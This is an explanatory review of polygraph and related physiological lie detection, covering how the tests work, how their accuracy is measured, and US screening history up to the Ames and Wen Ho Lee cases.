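# Physiological lie detection in border and security screening, from the polygraph to AVATAR

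## What lie detectors measure and how their accuracy is judged

Physiological lie detection uses changes in a person's body, such as sweating, breathing and blood pressure, to judge whether they are lying. The best-known instrument, the polygraph, grew out of measurements that researchers developed early in the twentieth century. Police use it on suspects, and security agencies, especially in the United States, use it on job applicants and staff in sensitive posts. Since 2001 governments have also paid for heat cameras, voice analysers and automated interviewing machines meant to do the same job faster or from a distance. The US government calls all of these methods credibility assessment.

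*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee of the US National Research Council, is a standard scientific review of the field. The committee observed that most of the newer technologies share the polygraph's basic assumption that someone with something to hide will react differently from someone without.

### What the instrument records

A polygraph usually takes three or four readings at once. A cuff around the upper arm tracks relative blood pressure and pulse. Electrodes on two fingers or the palm measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat gland activity. Bands around the chest and abdomen measure the rate and depth of breathing. Software, or a row of pens on older machines, plots the readings over time on what examiners call the chart.

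Hardly anyone disputes that the polygraph measures physiological responses quite well. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate from a British centre for security research, the psychologist Aldert Vrij criticised most polygraph testing. The forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin, who led the introduction of polygraph tests for sex offenders in Britain, defended it. Both agreed that the machine takes these measurements well.

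These readings are hard to interpret. Skin conductance responds to so many things that a rise is weak evidence of any particular cause. Blood pressure rises during any demanding mental task, whether an exam or an interrogation, and by different mechanisms in different people. Breathing disturbs the other readings, so examiners monitor it partly to rule out false signals. In the 1920s the physiologist Walter Cannon proposed that a general "fight-or-flight" discharge drives all these systems together. Later experiments found only weak correlations between these systems, and during some tasks heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions.

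A liar may well sweat from fear of detection, but a truthful person may also sweat from fear of being disbelieved, from anger at the question, or because an earlier false accusation ended badly. The National Research Council also pointed to experiments in which members of stigmatised groups showed cardiovascular signs of threat in settings much like a screening interview, although nobody had asked them to lie. It concluded that "there is no unique physiological response that indicates deception". Grubin, too, says the polygraph is not a lie detector.

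Examiners compare one person's reactions to different questions, because people vary too much in how strongly they react for the raw size of a response to mean anything. The test therefore depends on which questions the examiner chooses.

### The comparison question test

The most widely used format is the comparison question test. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* gives sample questions for a shop robbery. The relevant question is "Did you rob the Mart last night?" A comparison question might be "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?" The test also includes neutral questions, such as where the person has lived.

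The session begins with an interview that can last two hours or more. The examiner goes through every question in advance and tries to persuade the examinee that the instrument will catch any lie. Sometimes this includes a staged demonstration, which the National Research Council noted can involve deceiving the examinee. The examiner also steers the person into answering "no" to the comparison question. Almost everyone has taken something that wasn't theirs at some point, but the examiner gives the impression that admitting it would look bad, so the denial is probably a lie. In a variant, the examiner tells the person to lie on that question.

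The examiner then attaches the sensors. In a typical test about a single issue, Grubin says, the examiner asks three relevant questions three times each. For each sensor channel, the scorer compares the response to each relevant question with the response to a comparison question, rates the difference from −3 to +3, and adds up the ratings. The total determines whether the result is deceptive, truthful or inconclusive. A deceptive result usually leads to more questioning.

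The scoring assumes that truthful people react at least as strongly to the comparison question, on which they are lying, as to the relevant one. It also assumes that guilty people, who are lying on both, react more strongly to the relevant one because it threatens them more. The first assumption is the weaker one. A loyal weapons scientist may well react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft. Examiners also have latitude in wording and emphasis, and one who already suspects the person can unintentionally influence which question produces the stronger reaction. Grubin responds that this is bad practice, which supervision and quality control can correct.

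Researchers dispute whether any theory supports the test. Grubin holds that the polygraph detects salience, meaning how much a question matters to the person and how much mental work it provokes. Vrij replies that this theory belongs to a different test, and that Charles Honts, a leading researcher on the comparison question format, admits that nobody knows why it works. The National Research Council had already rejected a similar defence, arguing that if the test depended on a question's significance, examiners would choose bland comparison questions over provocative ones and would not rehearse the questions beforehand, because rehearsal dulls the reaction. Even if Grubin is right, salience differs from deceit, since an accusation of spying also matters a good deal to an innocent person.

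Trials can show that a lie detection test works on the people who took part, even if nobody knows why it works. But researchers cannot test a sample of undiscovered spies and terrorists, so confidence that the test would work on them has to come from understanding the mechanism.

### The concealed information test

The psychologist David Lykken devised the alternative, the concealed information test, in the 1950s. It looks for recognition and does not require the person to lie. Suppose a burglar took a gold ring. The examiner names or shows earrings, a necklace, the ring, a brooch and a bracelet. The ring stands out to the burglar, but not to someone who knows nothing of the burglary. It sets off the burglar's orienting response, the involuntary shift of attention that makes people turn their heads when they hear their name across a noisy room. *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response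 and Arousal Inhibition* lists the usual signs as a larger skin conductance response, reduced breathing movement and a slower heart rate.

An advantage of this design is that the probability of a chance result can be calculated. An innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the ring. If the examiner asks five such questions about separate details, the chance of reacting most strongly to the right item every time is (1/5)⁵, or about 0.0003. This calculation assumes that the items are equally interesting to an innocent person and that the details have not leaked. It can also be wrong for less obvious reasons. For example, a man who illegally owns one pistol may react to every question about handguns. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports that in Lykken's first experiment, the method identified 88 per cent of the volunteers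 who had committed a pretend crime and misclassified none of the others. Vrij, who is critical of other polygraph tests, calls this one brilliant.

The concealed information test works only if the examiner already knows the answer. An agency that wants to find out whether any of its staff has ever passed on secrets has no specific detail to test for. Investigators who know a good deal can sometimes get round this, for example by using the names of a terrorist group's leaders to test suspected members. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) went further by moving a dot across a map while recording the reactions of 81 volunteers, some of whom knew the site of a fictional attack. Only the informed volunteers reacted as the dot passed the target. Even with this method, the examiner has to know that there is an attack to ask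 about. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012) reported in *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* that police outside Japan had seldom used the test in real investigations.

### Screening and specific incidents

A specific-incident test concerns one known event, with questions such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Examiners give a screening test to many people when they know of no particular offence, so its questions have to be general, such as "Have you ever given classified information to an unauthorised person?" One employee might think of nothing when hearing that question, while another might remember carrying a badly wrapped report between buildings and react.

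Even examiners can be unsure what counts as a correct result. The National Research Council learned that 85 of the first 2,000 people screened at the US Department of Energy had shown significant reactions. All 85 admitted minor infractions, and officials then cleared them. These were false alarms if the programme was meant to find spies, but some staff counted them as successes.

Grubin argues that screening questions can be quite concrete. He attributes the difficulty to covering several topics at once, because a test on three topics gets only a third as many readings on each, and every added topic gives a truthful person another chance to fail. He still puts screening accuracy at around 80 per cent. Vrij asked for peer-reviewed research to support that figure, and Grubin had none to offer.

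### Simulated guilt and ground truth

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need ground truth, or independent knowledge of who was lying. They usually get it by staging a mock crime. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example. Each of 39 volunteers, mostly students and staff of a university in Kraków, picked a sealed envelope. Twenty envelopes held instructions to put on a cap and gloves, take a key from a lecturer's jacket, enter the office, copy exam questions from the lecturer's email and hide them in a black bag. The other 19 volunteers waited. All 39 then took a concealed information test, and a second examiner who did not know the assignments scored the charts. The examiner could score 34 of the 39 and classified 15 of 17 correctly in each group.

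Such a study shows only that a procedure works on similar people in a similar situation. The thief in Kraków had the experimenters' permission and risked nothing. Other studies come closer to border screening. In *Using Polygraph to Detect Passengers Carrying Illegal Items* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), volunteers packed pretend drugs or a pretend bomb and lied about their luggage, but the stakes were still pretend. Several theories of the polygraph hold that fear of punishment drives the reaction, so defenders can argue that real liars should be easier to catch. But the same fear also affects truthful people with a job or a visa to lose. The National Research Council judged that laboratory studies tend to overestimate accuracy, because real examinees, examiners and cases vary far more.

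Vrij argues that studying real tests does not solve this problem, because errors in the field go unnoticed. When a liar passes, nobody investigates further, and the result is recorded as correct. When someone fails, the examiner presses for an explanation, and anything the person admits seems to confirm the result. Without knowing how many liars were tested, nobody can calculate what share of them the test caught, and collecting more field results does not help.

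Grubin points out that about two-thirds of the sex offenders who fail his programme's tests go on to disclose something. These disclosures are useful to probation officers but are weak evidence of accuracy, because pressure alone can produce admissions. In one experiment that the National Research Council describes, researchers wired students to a fake lie detector and asked whether they had received the answers to a test in advance. Thirteen of 20 admitted it, compared with one of 20 who were not wired up. The fake detector had what reviewers call utility, a practical benefit such as confessions or deterrence, but no validity, because it measured nothing.

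The lack of ground truth is also a problem for scoring software. Developers trained one program on 2,094 field polygraph recordings, but Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, objected that the labels were only examiners' opinions. The developers had reviewed and changed 30 doubtful labels, but this replaced one opinion with another. A program trained this way can learn to agree with examiners, but how often it is wrong about lying remains unknown.

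### Errors, thresholds and base rates

A test errs when it marks a truthful person as deceptive (a false positive) or passes a deceptive person (a false negative). Sensitivity is the share of deceptive people the test catches, and specificity is the share of truthful people it clears.

Neither figure is fixed, because someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at which a result counts as deceptive. In the Kraków study the polygraph score could reach 8 and the researchers drew the line at 5. A lower line catches more of the guilty and more of the innocent with them. The National Research Council illustrated the exchange with three settings of a single hypothetical test:

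| Threshold | Deceptive people caught | Truthful people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50% | 12% |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Suspicious | 88% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, called the accuracy index, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfection. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. The test in the table has an index of 0.8. The index does not depend on the threshold, which is a policy decision about which error matters more. Examiners do not all set the threshold alike. In a 1981 experiment, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 charts, and their false positive rates at the same nominal cut-off ranged from 27 to 76 per cent.

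The accuracy index is less familiar than "per cent correct" but harder to inflate. Celniak and colleagues report that the polygraph correctly classified 88 per cent of volunteers, or 30 of the 34 whose charts were scored. Including the five volunteers whose charts the examiner set aside lowers the figure to 77 per cent.

Per cent correct also depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty of what the test looks for. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are actually deceptive, depends on the base rate too, and is the figure that matters most to anyone who has failed the test.

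Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The proportion of people failing a test who are lying depends on how many liars are in the group tested. If a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity is given to 1,000 people of whom 10 are lying, it catches 9 liars but also flags 99 of the 990 truthful people, so only one in twelve of those who fail is a liar. The National Research Council's best-known table shows the same calculation for ten spies among 10,000 employees. If the test is instead given to 1,000 suspects of whom half are guilty, nine in ten of those who fail are liars. Results from laboratory studies, which usually make about half the volunteers guilty, are therefore little direct guide to what a failed test means at an airport. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because in the group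 with 10 liars, a test that passed everybody would be 99 per cent correct without catching any of them.

### Why a model needs new people

Many newer devices replace the human scorer with a statistical model, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates liars from truthful people in a set of examples. With enough measurements and few enough people, some combination will separate the two groups by chance. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, simulated a tool with 19 indicators that had no connection with lying. When the tool was fitted to 40 people and scored on the same 40, it could appear up to 84 per cent accurate.

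The remedy is a held-out test, which scores the model only on people whose data were not used to build it. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They set aside a few people, build the model on the rest, score it on those few, and repeat until everyone has been scored. Kleinberg and colleagues applied cross-validation to real data from SCAN, a method of analysing written statements in which the FBI has had training, and accuracy fell from 61.5 per cent to 51.3 per cent, no better than chance.

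A model should be tested on different people from those it was trained on. The Kraków team also tracked the volunteers' eyes and had 819 recordings from 39 people. If one person's recordings had been used for both training and testing, the model could have learned to recognise that individual. The team therefore held out all the recordings of two participants at a time, and its best model classified 37 of the 39 people correctly. The other two kinds of model it tried reached only 64 and 74 per cent. The best result still calls for some caution, because the team tried many settings and chose the model by its score on the held-out participants, so luck may have raised that score.

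A harder check is to test a model on data from a separate study. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of software that looks for lies in people's words. Models tested on a different dataset scored 4.7 percentage points lower than models cross-validated within one dataset. Only 24 per cent of the models had been tested on a different dataset.

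## How the polygraph moved from police work to loyalty screening, 1895 to 1988

Lie detection with instruments began as an aid to detectives. In the mid-1890s the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso had criminal suspects put a hand through a rubber membrane into a container of water. His apparatus measured the volume of blood flowing into the hand and traced it on smoked paper, according to *The Truth About The Lie Detector*, a history in the magazine Invention & Technology. Lombroso took a drop in blood pressure as the sign of a lie. In one case he used as evidence, he judged a man accused of robbery innocent, and the police later confirmed it. Another Italian, Vittorio Benussi, studied breathing in 1914 and reported that the ratio of inhalation to exhalation was larger after a lie than after an honest answer.

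The idea reached the United States through Hugo Münsterberg, a German psychologist at Harvard, who proposed in 1908 that courts might use such measurements. His student William Moulton Marston began testing the idea in 1915. Marston's son later credited his mother, Elizabeth, who had noticed that her blood pressure seemed to climb when she was angry or excited. Marston took a person's blood pressure about five times a minute during questioning, using a doctor's cuff and stethoscope, and drew a curve through the readings. In 1917 he called the method a "practically infallible" test of deception.

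When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Marston offered his method to the National Research Council for catching spies. He reported "remarkable results" from 30 tests, followed by 20 cases in a Boston court. John Shepard, who assessed the work for the council, objected that so many circumstances produce the same bodily changes that judging an individual case would be practically impossible. He also suggested changes to the experiments to guard against bias. Marston later tested 100 criminal cases in Boston and wrote in 1938 that he had been right in 97 of them.

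Accounts of Marston's work became more favorable over time. A House of Representatives report, which the American Polygraph Association (1976) reprinted, described him as the head of a National Research Council committee that had found his test 97 per cent reliable. When the council checked its archives for its 2003 review, it found that it had never hired Marston or sponsored his work. Marston and the historian Geoffrey Bunn both refer to wartime tests on spies, but the council could find no details of them.

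Marston also tried to get his test into court. James Frye had confessed to murdering a Washington doctor and then withdrawn the confession. Marston tested him in jail and believed him, but the trial judge refused to hear the evidence. In 1923 an appeal court upheld the refusal because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among physiologists and psychologists. That standard remained the dominant rule on scientific evidence for 70 years. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that later discussion of the case indicated that Frye was guilty, so Marston may have been wrong to believe him.

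### Larson, Keeler and the American market

In 1921, John Larson, a researcher and police officer in Berkeley, California, built a machine to detect lies. He reasoned that if Marston could catch lies with occasional readings, a continuous record would miss nothing. George Haney, who took part in the first experiments, recalled in *Report on the Possible Uses of the Polygraph* (1951) that Larson combined existing instruments: a blood pressure gauge, a device for recording breathing, a moving paper chart and a timer that marked intervals on the chart.

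Larson alternated questions about the offence with irrelevant ones, such as "Is your name Jane?" In an early case he tested 38 women in a student dormitory to find a shoplifter, and the woman he picked out later confessed. By about 1923 he had reported on some 100 criminal suspects. But an innocent person may react more strongly to an accusation than to a question about her own name. The examiner John Reid introduced comparison questions in the 1950s to address this problem. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was still relying mainly on the older format in 1983.

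Larson came to believe that the machine worked mostly by intimidation, and called it a "psychological third degree", after the slang for brutal police questioning. Leonarde Keeler, who had worked with him as a high-school student, had fewer doubts. Keeler built a portable version in 1926 and in the 1930s added a channel for the skin's electrical resistance, which completed the set of readings that examiners still use. He admitted that there was no such thing as a lie detector and compared his work to medical diagnosis. Before the real questions, he had the examinee pick a card from a marked deck and deny holding it, and then he named the card. Haney wrote that his own and Keeler's laboratories in Chicago tested thousands of people with "rather marked success", but gave no error rates.

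In an early espionage case, in May 1938, the FBI gave a polygraph test to Ignatz Griebl, an army reserve doctor suspected of coordinating a German spy ring. Griebl fled to Germany five days later. *Ignatz Theodor Griebl*, published by AntiPolygraph.org, a website critical of the test, quotes the lead investigator, Leon Turrou, as writing that the results "made us relax all vigilance". Turrou's memoir nevertheless described Keeler's machine as extremely valuable and scientifically sound, provided an expert operated it.

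Invention & Technology describes the polygraph as almost unknown in Europe. The National Research Council names Israel, Japan and Canada as other countries that use it, but none adopted it as widely as the United States. The historian Ken Alder, whose account the council summarises, contrasts its inventors, Larson and Keeler. Larson published in scientific journals, tried to standardise the interview and doubted that the results belonged in court. Keeler patented his hardware, decided who could buy it and marketed the method to businesses and government without systematically submitting it to other scientists for review. He also wanted examiners to have more discretion. The contrast suggests that the machine spread largely because Keeler was good at selling it.

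The council itself gave more weight to people's belief in the machine. It compared the polygraph with older truth rituals, in which a trained official uses a procedure that everyone present trusts. Americans widely believed that the polygraph was nearly infallible, so guilty people confessed to avoid it and accused people took it to clear their names. Marston promoted this belief for years. In 1928 he tested blonde, brunette and red-haired showgirls on a New York stage, and in 1938 he appeared in Gillette advertisements, reading the charts of men as they shaved. He also created the comic-book heroine Wonder Woman, whose lasso makes people tell the truth.

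The two explanations are compatible. Salesmanship can explain how the machine reached so many police departments and companies. Belief in the machine better explains why buyers were satisfied, because a frightened examinee may confess whether or not the chart means anything. The courts probably influenced the market too. Most trials excluded polygraph evidence, so examiners had good reason to look for customers who did not have to convince a judge, most obviously employers and security agencies.

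### Oak Ridge

The wartime tests on prisoners are poorly documented. John Linehan wrote in the journal of the American Polygraph Association (1990) that Russell Chatham, a former police examiner, worked with Keeler and others to test German prisoners of war at Camp Wetherill in Rhode Island. Linehan did not give the number of prisoners or the results. The local history site Small State Big History describes a school at Fort Wetherill, approved in June 1945, that trained policemen for occupied Germany. The examiners may well have used the tests to choose the school's students.

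The first large screening programme began a few months later at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the US government produced uranium for nuclear weapons. Security officers there had two worries. Physical searches for stolen uranium would have meant strip-searching the workforce, and a background check at hiring could not show whether an employee had since become disloyal. They hired Keeler, who started work with Chatham on 17 February 1946 and tested 690 employees of the building that handled the final product. Linehan lists what the employees admitted:

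| Admission | Employees |
|---|---:|
| Stealing tools or supplies | 75 |
| Using an alias | 22 |
| Concealing a spill of product material | 11 |
| Stealing product material | 9 |
| Knowing of others who had stolen it | 7 |
| Revealing secret information | 5 |

Linehan reported this as 129 people with adverse admissions, or 18.7 per cent. The total includes the seven who informed on colleagues, and more than half of the 129 had stolen tools or supplies. The most serious admissions for national security came from the nine who had taken product material and the five who had given away secrets. These 14 were only about 2 per cent of those tested, but they were worth finding at a plant that made material for atomic bombs.

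Officials also claimed that the polygraph deterred misconduct, which would make it useful whether or not it detected lies accurately. They estimated that careless talk about secret work fell by 50 to 70 per cent, and one supervisor complained that employees expecting a test had returned so many tools that his inventory was wrong. The returned tools are decent evidence that people feared the machine. The estimate is much weaker evidence, because nobody appears to have measured careless talk and, as one security officer acknowledged, the plant had expanded its security education over the same period.

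*Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph* (Sapirie, 1947) records that by June 1947 officials wanted a policy decision on extending the tests at two Oak Ridge plants. The programme grew, and Chatham's company employed eleven examiners and tested up to 100 people a day, using two large trucks as mobile laboratories for construction workers. Employees who handled the final product took a test every three months, and others took one once or twice a year.

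The questions changed as well. Examiners asked employees whether they had removed uranium since their last test, but also whether they sympathised with communism and "Do you intend to do damage to this project or the United States?" Investigators could sometimes check whether a theft had happened, but nobody could check an intention or a sympathy, so these questions made the test's accuracy harder for researchers to score.

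A 1951 case illustrates how the screening worked. An engineer from New York, who wanted to visit a restricted area, reacted to questions about un-American organisations. He then named friends who had been Communists around 1939 and admitted that he was not using his legal name. A full FBI investigation found that his first wife had registered to vote as a Communist. Officials barred him from Oak Ridge but let him keep his limited access to secrets in New York. The test had led to a useful inquiry, but it uncovered old associations and no evidence of spying.

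Few employees objected openly. Five of the first 690 did, and four of them withdrew their objections when they learned that examiners would not ask about their private lives. In a 1951 survey of about 60 employees, only two showed resentment. However, plant supervisors had picked the employees surveyed, and people who need a security clearance have reason not to criticize the process.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the plant from the army, ended the programme in April 1953, saying that the polygraph added only marginally to security. Alder reports that the tests had led to many employees being fired and that the programme ended amid accusations of coercion. Linehan thought ending it was a mistake. He cited a 1984 news report that 1,710 pounds of bomb-grade uranium had gone missing from the plant over three decades, and argued that continued testing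 might have prevented some of the loss. But he had no figure for losses while the tests were running, and the missing uranium was not necessarily stolen.

### Interpreters, refugees and intelligence staff

Examiners used the same approach in the Korean War. In November 1950 Haney, then working with Chatham, tested 38 Korean interpreters and other staff for the US Eighth Army. He asked whether they were loyal to South Korea, whether they had Communist friends or relatives, and whether they had "at any time in recent months" wished for a northern victory. In his summaries he recommended 29 people and marked nine as doubtful or unsafe, although the individual entries add up to only eight.

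Haney concluded from the first 25 tests that Koreans reacted as clearly as white people and presented no special problem, though he had no ground truth for any of the tests. One man admitted, after questioning, that he had Communist friends and relatives, and Haney did not recommend him for sensitive work. Another had Communist friends who had fled north and a cousin in the North Korean army, but Haney recommended him because his chart was clear. The chart could therefore outweigh facts from the interview. Haney also believed that the polygraph worked best on job applicants' past actions, not their future intentions, which fits poorly with asking people what they had wished for. Later that month he tested two captured Chinese captains.

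In fiscal year 1963 the US Army gave 3,494 polygraph tests as part of a programme to enlist Cuban refugees, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Use of Polygraphs by the Federal Government* (1964). The committee called the situation unique because the armed forces did not normally test recruits, and it recorded no results.

By then routine polygraph screening was well established at the intelligence agencies. The examiner Cleve Backster set up the programme at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which told the committee that "all applicants and employees" took polygraph tests. The NSA required a test of every civilian applicant but tested existing staff only when an investigation had run into difficulty. Both agencies described the tests as voluntary. The CIA said it would consider a refusal along with everything else it knew about an applicant, and the NSA said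 a refusal would call for a more exhaustive investigation. Both kept the number of tests secret.

### The Moss inquiry

In 1963 the executive branch proposed using lie detectors to find the source of leaks, and a House subcommittee under John Moss, a California Democrat, made the first congressional study of the government's polygraphs, sending a questionnaire to 58 agencies. Nineteen replied that they allowed polygraph testing. Excluding the CIA and the NSA, they had carried out 19,122 tests in a year (19,796 in later reports). They owned 512 machines and had authorised 639 employees to use them, most of whom spent little of their time on testing.

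The agencies disagreed about how useful the polygraph was. The FBI warned against relying on it alone. The Office of Naval Intelligence called it an invaluable aid but, in the same reply, estimated its accuracy at 70 per cent at best. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had once tested its Oak Ridge workers every few months, had used the polygraph in just one of the 29,300 security clearances it processed that year.

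In 1964 the subcommittee heard from examiners, researchers and officials. It also published *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), a declassified version of a secret 1962 Pentagon study. The study mentioned proposals to add other measurements, such as facial temperature, which researchers had barely studied. The full committee reported in March 1965 that "There is no 'lie detector,' neither machine nor human." It found that federal investigators had given many thousands of tests without trying to establish whether examiners could recognise a lie. It asked for research, better training and truly voluntary tests, and recommended banning the polygraph in all but the most serious national security and criminal cases.

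President Lyndon Johnson set up an interagency committee, which also found too little evidence that the tests were valid and considered them an invasion of privacy. New civil service rules then prohibited polygraph screening of applicants for ordinary federal posts but allowed it at agencies whose work approached the CIA's in sensitivity, although nobody had shown that the test was any more accurate there.

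Most of the research Congress had asked for did not happen. The air force provided $200,000 in 1966, but researchers spent only about $112,000, and the Pentagon later judged the resulting studies inadequate for determining the polygraph's validity. Testing did decline, to 6,946 examinations in 1973, of which the NSA conducted 3,081.

After new hearings in 1974, the House committee went further and in 1976 recommended that federal agencies stop using polygraphs. Thirteen members dissented, pointing out that no witness had asked for a complete ban and that a ban would stop an employee under suspicion from taking a test to prove his innocence. The American Polygraph Association objected that none of the people who prepared the report had attended the hearings. Congress did not enact the ban. The same report described a device from Israel's Weizmann Institute that used microwaves to track breathing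 through stomach movements, without the person's knowledge. The committee noted that the device might allow secret, random testing at airports and border crossings.

### The 1983 study

Congress took up polygraph screening again in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to use it much more widely. The Pentagon proposed tests at irregular intervals for people with access to highly classified information. In March 1983 a presidential directive let agencies require tests in leak investigations and penalise employees who refused. Congress had meanwhile asked the Office of Technology Assessment to review the science.

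The office found that federal agencies gave 22,597 polygraph examinations in 1982, more than in 1963. The NSA gave 9,672 of them, mainly to job applicants, and the CIA declined to provide figures. Outside these two agencies, more than 90 per cent of the tests were for criminal investigations.

Nearly all the evidence came from there too. The office reviewed 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards and found that the share of guilty people detected ranged from about 35 to 100 per cent. It declined to give a single accuracy figure because examiners, questions and examinees differed too much between studies. It concluded that the polygraph did better than chance in specific-incident tests in criminal cases, with error rates that "could be considered significant".

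The Office of Technology Assessment found only four relevant studies of personnel screening. All had serious flaws, and none tested the uses that the administration was proposing. Two simulated pre-employment screening, one of them with military intelligence staff, and neither adequately resembled a national security examination. The office concluded that the research did not establish the validity of screening tests, but this lack of evidence does not prove that screening fails.

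Some of its other arguments did not depend on those four studies. It calculated that if one person in 1,000 were guilty, even a 99 per cent accurate test would flag about ten innocent people for each guilty one. Spies may also be trained to pass, and missing a single spy can do great damage. Penalties for refusing the test might make it less accurate, since examiners themselves consider voluntary cooperation important.

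Defenders of the polygraph could point to a 1980 survey for the Director of Central Intelligence, which found it the most productive method of background investigation. The Department of Defense (1984) published *The Accuracy and Utility of Polygraph Testing*, which included espionage cases and crimes that had come to light in screening. The Office of Technology Assessment had not set out to study the polygraph's usefulness and did not deny it, but suspected that the NSA, and possibly the CIA, used the polygraph mainly as "a technique of interrogation to encourage admissions". If so, the survey and the case histories were evidence of the polygraph's usefulness but not its accuracy.

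Congress blocked the Pentagon's new rules until April 1984. It did not stop the intelligence agencies from screening.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

By this time, most polygraph tests in the United States took place in private companies. Keeler had foreseen this business in 1931, and it grew quickly after the war. One firm in Dallas tested 42,000 job applicants in 1964. In *Lie Detectors*, the journalist Stanley Meisler wrote in the 1960s that big stores were using the machine to look for "pilferers, perverts or pinkos". Examiners asked applicants about drug use, undisclosed pregnancies and how long they meant to stay. Supermarkets had their staff report on careless colleagues.

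Employers saw the polygraph as a cheap defence against staff theft, which one estimate put at up to $10 billion a year. They could also cite a survey in which 86 per cent of applicants called the test fair, although the researchers questioned them straight after the examination, when many may have thought their answers could still affect their applications. The Office of Technology Assessment found no formal study of costs and benefits, and no research on whether test results predicted employees' later behaviour.

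Massachusetts banned compulsory polygraph tests in employment in 1959, and by 1983 eighteen states and the District of Columbia restricted them. Employers got around these laws, for example by telling a worker that he was under suspicion and could keep his job if he found some way to show his innocence. In 1985 the House Subcommittee on Employment Opportunities heard testimony on two bills for a national ban (*Polygraphs in the Workplace*, 1985).

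In 1988, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bars most private employers from requiring applicants or staff to take a lie detector test. The Act exempts federal, state and local government agencies and some businesses, including security firms. The National Research Council attributes the law largely to doubts about the validity of screening.

Those doubts applied equally to the government's own tests, where the base rate was probably less favourable because spying is much rarer than stealing from an employer. Supporters of the exemption defended it by pointing to how much the agencies had to protect and to the admissions their examiners obtained. The exemption was still in place in 2025, when most private employers could not test their staff but the FBI had begun testing its own for leaks to the press, according to NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs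 to find leakers*.

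## The spy cases of the 1990s and the National Academies review of 2003

Intelligence agencies kept polygraph screening after 1988 because they believed it protected secrets. They continued it in the 1990s even after learning that a Soviet spy had passed the CIA's tests. Later that decade, a suspected leak of nuclear secrets to China led Congress to require screening for thousands of people at the weapons laboratories. Scientists there objected, and the dispute prompted the National Research Council's review.

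### Aldrich Ames

When Aldrich Ames joined the CIA as a clerk in 1962, he told the polygraph examiner that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle from a liquor shop, and he passed the test. By 1983 he was a counterintelligence chief for Soviet operations, with access to the agency's cases involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. In April 1985, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington containing a request for $50,000. In June he handed over documents identifying more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. The Soviet authorities executed several of the people he betrayed. He kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994, by which time he may have received about $2.5 million.

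During those nine years the CIA gave him polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and he passed both. According to the Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, a draft report by the agency's inspector general criticised the polygraph office for passing Ames despite signs that he had lied on key financial questions. Because an agency acts on the examiner's verdict, both tests were false negatives even if, as defenders of the polygraph can argue, the examiners were at fault. Ames had also paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000, which the CIA could have looked into without a polygraph.

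Other tests from the same period had mixed results. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, whom it was training for a post in Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination. This kept an unsuitable officer out of a sensitive job, but Howard already knew about several operations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that he is believed to have revealed them to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in revenge. Polygraph tests also supported a Marine guard's denial that he had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow, and he was probably telling the truth.

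In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee who had often struggled to get through routine polygraph tests and was spending far more than the job paid. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the loss of Soviet sources, while Ames, who had passed his polygraph, was still working for the KGB.

### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, took three polygraph tests over 15 years. The National Research Council reconstructed the history of these tests from a partly declassified Justice Department report and two books. The FBI gave Lee the first test in January 1984, after reports that he had been in unauthorised contact with Chinese representatives. His first answers seem to have prompted more questions. The examiner judged his replies to these truthful,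 and the FBI closed the case.

A contractor for the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the laboratory, gave Lee the second test in December 1998. In the interview beforehand, Lee disclosed that two Chinese weapons scientists had visited his Beijing hotel room in 1988. One had asked about the detonation system of the W88, an American warhead, and Lee said he had replied that he did not know. The examiner then asked four questions, including "Have you ever committed espionage against the United States?", and concluded that Lee's denials were truthful.

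Within weeks, supervisors at the department reviewed the charts and said they could not reproduce that result or offer an opinion of their own. The FBI's polygraph unit decided that Lee had not passed and seemed "inconclusive if not deceptive". CBS News later broadcast what appeared to be the score sheets of three examiners, all of whom had found no significant response. Stroh (2000), in *Are polygraph tests lying to us?*, asked how one test could lead investigators to opposite conclusions. The scoring rules partly explain this. A total above +3 counted as truthful, a total below −3 as deceptive and anything between as inconclusive. A one-point disagreement could therefore turn a pass into an inconclusive result, but a swing from truthful to deceptive takes a much larger one. Without the charts, the council could not say which reading was right.

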